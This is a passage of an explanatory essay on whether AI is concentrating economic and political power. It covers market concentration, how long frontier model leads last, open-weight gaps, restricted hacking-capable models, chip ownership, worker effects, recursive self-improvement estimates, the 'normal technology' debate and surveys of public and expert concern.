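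Investors can also pull their money out quickly. Barr expected the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year, and warned that hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares might all have to sell at once if AI investments fell sharply. A crash would slow the richest companies' spending, but it might also leave them with fewer rivals, since weaker companies already pay much more to borrow.

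According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, Barr said at Yale on 12 November that if a few AI firms came to dominate, the wealth of their owners and managers would surge, and smaller businesses might lose market share to large ones that could afford better AI. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* quotes him as saying the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented". But he said that vigorous competition had kept access fairly broad so far, and that many businesses might need only small, cheap models.

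Barr reported that the labour share of US national income had fallen to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. It had stayed between 60 and 65% for decades after the Second World War. The decline began in 2001, so owners were already gaining on workers before AI could do much of the work, though part of the decline comes from measurement problems. It was especially steep in the past year, when AI might be expected to start having an effect, but Barr said AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

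Some of the people gaining this power say they are uneasy about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published two months later, he wrote that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune had equalled about 2% of American output and that Elon Musk's was already a larger share. Amodei knows the industry well, but he benefits if people see his company as the responsible one, so the financial figures are better evidence than his discomfort.

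### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, a little over three months.

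This is strong evidence against a runaway leader so far, but the count makes the competition look a little more open than it is. Sometimes a company's new model just replaces its old one, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the top of Epoch's table from GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Some leads are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. And Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

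Power can therefore be concentrated in a group even if the group's leading member keeps changing. Three companies that take turns in the lead might still agree on prices, lobby for the same laws or obey the same president.

Open-weight models are a better test of whether control is spreading beyond that group, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how far they trail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately tested hacking ability.

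| Who measured it | What they measured | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

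These figures don't form a clear trend, because the tests and methods differ. A particular model can also be further behind than the average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in China in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch's index. Closed models had passed that score seven months earlier, although the margins of error are wide enough to explain much of the difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in real work.

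#### Models that few people can use

All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. Suppose open-weight models trail released models by four months, and the leading company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. The company is then seven months ahead of open-weight models, though the published gap is only four.

Such delays have become more important. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. The jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in the model was one of the largest it had seen. In September OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, and later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

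The companies had good safety reasons for this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. But restricting a model also lets its developer choose who gets the best tools first, so a bank on the access list can repair its software months before a rival that isn't.

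### What gets cheap

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. If the cost fell fortyfold each year, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents in two. Epoch AI sees falling prices as a sign of both competition and better efficiency. It also found that the best models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier.

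Whether cheap, older AI spreads power depends on what people use it for. If a shopkeeper's model does her accounts correctly, it doesn't matter for that task that a supermarket has a better one. But if she competes with the supermarket on price, or hackers attack her till, the difference between her model and her opponent's may decide who wins, and an older model may be useless.

Companies can also stop publishing their models. Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to download, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. Copies already downloaded remain available, but they would soon fall behind if nobody paid to train new open models.

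### Free models and scarce chips

Models can spread while control of hardware stays concentrated, because copying a model costs almost nothing but running it takes chips. Suppose a university and a technology company have the same model, and each copy needs eight chips. The university has 80 chips, enough to run ten copies, while the company has 800,000, enough to run 100,000. The company's model is no more capable, but the company has ten thousand times as much AI labour. It can test more ideas, handle more customers or search more surveillance footage.

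Control of AI hardware is far more concentrated than control of AI models. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that companies buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over 60% of the world's cloud computing market, though much of that computing is unrelated to AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that roughly three-quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. The data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

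Renting spreads the use of this hardware, since a small company can rent a thousand chips for a day. But the owner can raise the rent or end the contract, and a government can order the owner to do either. The renter has access to AI but not much control over it, which may be a kind of domination in Pettit's sense.

### Who gains at work

A well-known study suggested that AI would narrow the differences between workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to *AI And The Economy* (Jefferson, 2025), agents solved 14% more problems per hour on average with the assistant. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced barely gained, apparently because the assistant had learned from the best agents and passed on their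 methods.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser in a randomised trial. Those already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The weaker entrepreneurs seem to have asked about harder problems, for which the advice was less useful. A business owner who can ask an AI anything has more room for bad judgement than a support agent whose AI suggests the next sentence.

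People who are already better off also use AI more at work. Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, cited a survey showing that the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% the following summer. Younger, better educated and higher-paid workers used it most. But in August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement.

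Even if AI always helped weaker workers most, it might not give workers as a group more power. When a novice with an AI assistant can nearly match an expert, the expert becomes easier to replace. Pay could become more equal among workers while the employer keeps most of the gain.

### How strong is the capability loop?

Companies would find it much harder to catch up if AI began to improve itself quickly, so the most important measurements are of how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which nobody outside the company has repeated.

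The same company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast if people did the rest at their usual speed. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the clearest account of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a developer added no more staff or chips. Their basic condition is

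a + bc > 1

When existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, the speed at which new ones are discovered changes by a%, apart from any help from AI. The value of a is below 1 when good ideas get harder to find. A 1% gain in efficiency also raises AI's capabilities by b%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by c%. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total, a + bc, is 0.8, so algorithms keep improving but their growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and their growth rate rises.

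Using the limited data available, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the feedback to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents seems to be about 9%. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, short of the required factor of 4. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

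The 9% is a rough estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though they were using much older tools. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also range from threefold to tenfold a year, and AI companies don't publish how much computing power their research agents use. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release such figures, which would take little effort and greatly improve public knowledge.

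In the first months of 2026, open-weight models trailed the leading model by eight points on average, according to Epoch AI. At the estimated gain of 9% a point, a lead of that size would roughly double a developer's research productivity. But once the leading model goes on sale, rivals can rent it for their own engineers, so the leader has this advantage only while it keeps its best model to itself. Companies are increasingly withholding models, which could therefore strengthen the loop even when they do it for safety.

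#### Spurts and shortages

A real acceleration could still be brief if AI can improve only some of the processes that training depends on, because the others would eventually become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues call these accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably be much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at others.

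For the same reason, AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at running a business or an army. AI would then be improving itself without giving its owner much power over anyone else.

Chips may limit the loop more than ideas do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If AI researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, even a very capable model won't help a developer who lacks the chips to test its ideas. That would put small rivals with an open-weight model at a disadvantage, but it could also slow the loop.

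Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips to relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already at work. It is slower than software improving software, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them, but it favours the companies that already have the customers.

### The case for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that none of this will happen suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption stays slow, because companies must reorganise their work, train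 staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

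Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. A program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that people can keep it from gaining much power of its own by limiting what it is allowed to do.

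They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because that would create the concentration people fear, along with a single point of failure. They would rather make society resilient, for example by using AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. The Firefox result complicates this plan, since the attacks came from the repairs themselves, but delivering updates faster would solve much of that problem.

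The blogger Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, replied that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies because workers can open a chatbot on their phones without waiting for their employers to rebuild the factory. He added that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Anthropic's sales support his first point. The number of its customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months, according to Khaleej Times. But sales figures don't measure how deeply those customers have changed their work, and Barr said in November 2026 that implementation was still limited.

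In November 2025, people from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong artificial general intelligence existed, and that such a system would not be normal if someone built and deployed it soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether and when that will happen.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy offers less protection against political power than against mass unemployment. A government only needs to persuade its own police to buy facial recognition, and an AI laboratory can use a new model for research the day it finishes training. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption does apply to the most extreme fears. A regime that wanted to replace its whole army, tax office and court system with AI would have to reorganise the largest institutions in the country, and it would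 still need loyal people until it finished.

### What people fear

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions. They invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 71% for AI worsening economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals, and 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

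The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 American AI experts that summer and autumn. In the surveys, 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives. But 76% of the experts and only 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. Pew drew the adults from a standing panel. The response rate for such surveys is typically about 3%, counting everyone who declines to join the panel or later drops out, though Pew adjusts the results to match the population. Pew found the experts through conference programmes, so they don't represent the whole field.

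Respondents were not asked whether control of AI was passing to fewer people, and they could say a scenario deserved extreme concern without thinking it likely. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how dictatorships survive. The 85% who did not take Grace's survey may have been less worried than those who did, or just busier. Both surveys predate the restricted models and enormous share sales of 2026.

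The surveys are better evidence about possible opposition. They show that fear of authoritarian use is common among the people who build AI, some of whom could refuse to help, and that more than half of Americans want more control than they have. How much this matters depends on whether those people organise and whether a law or an election gives them something to organise around.
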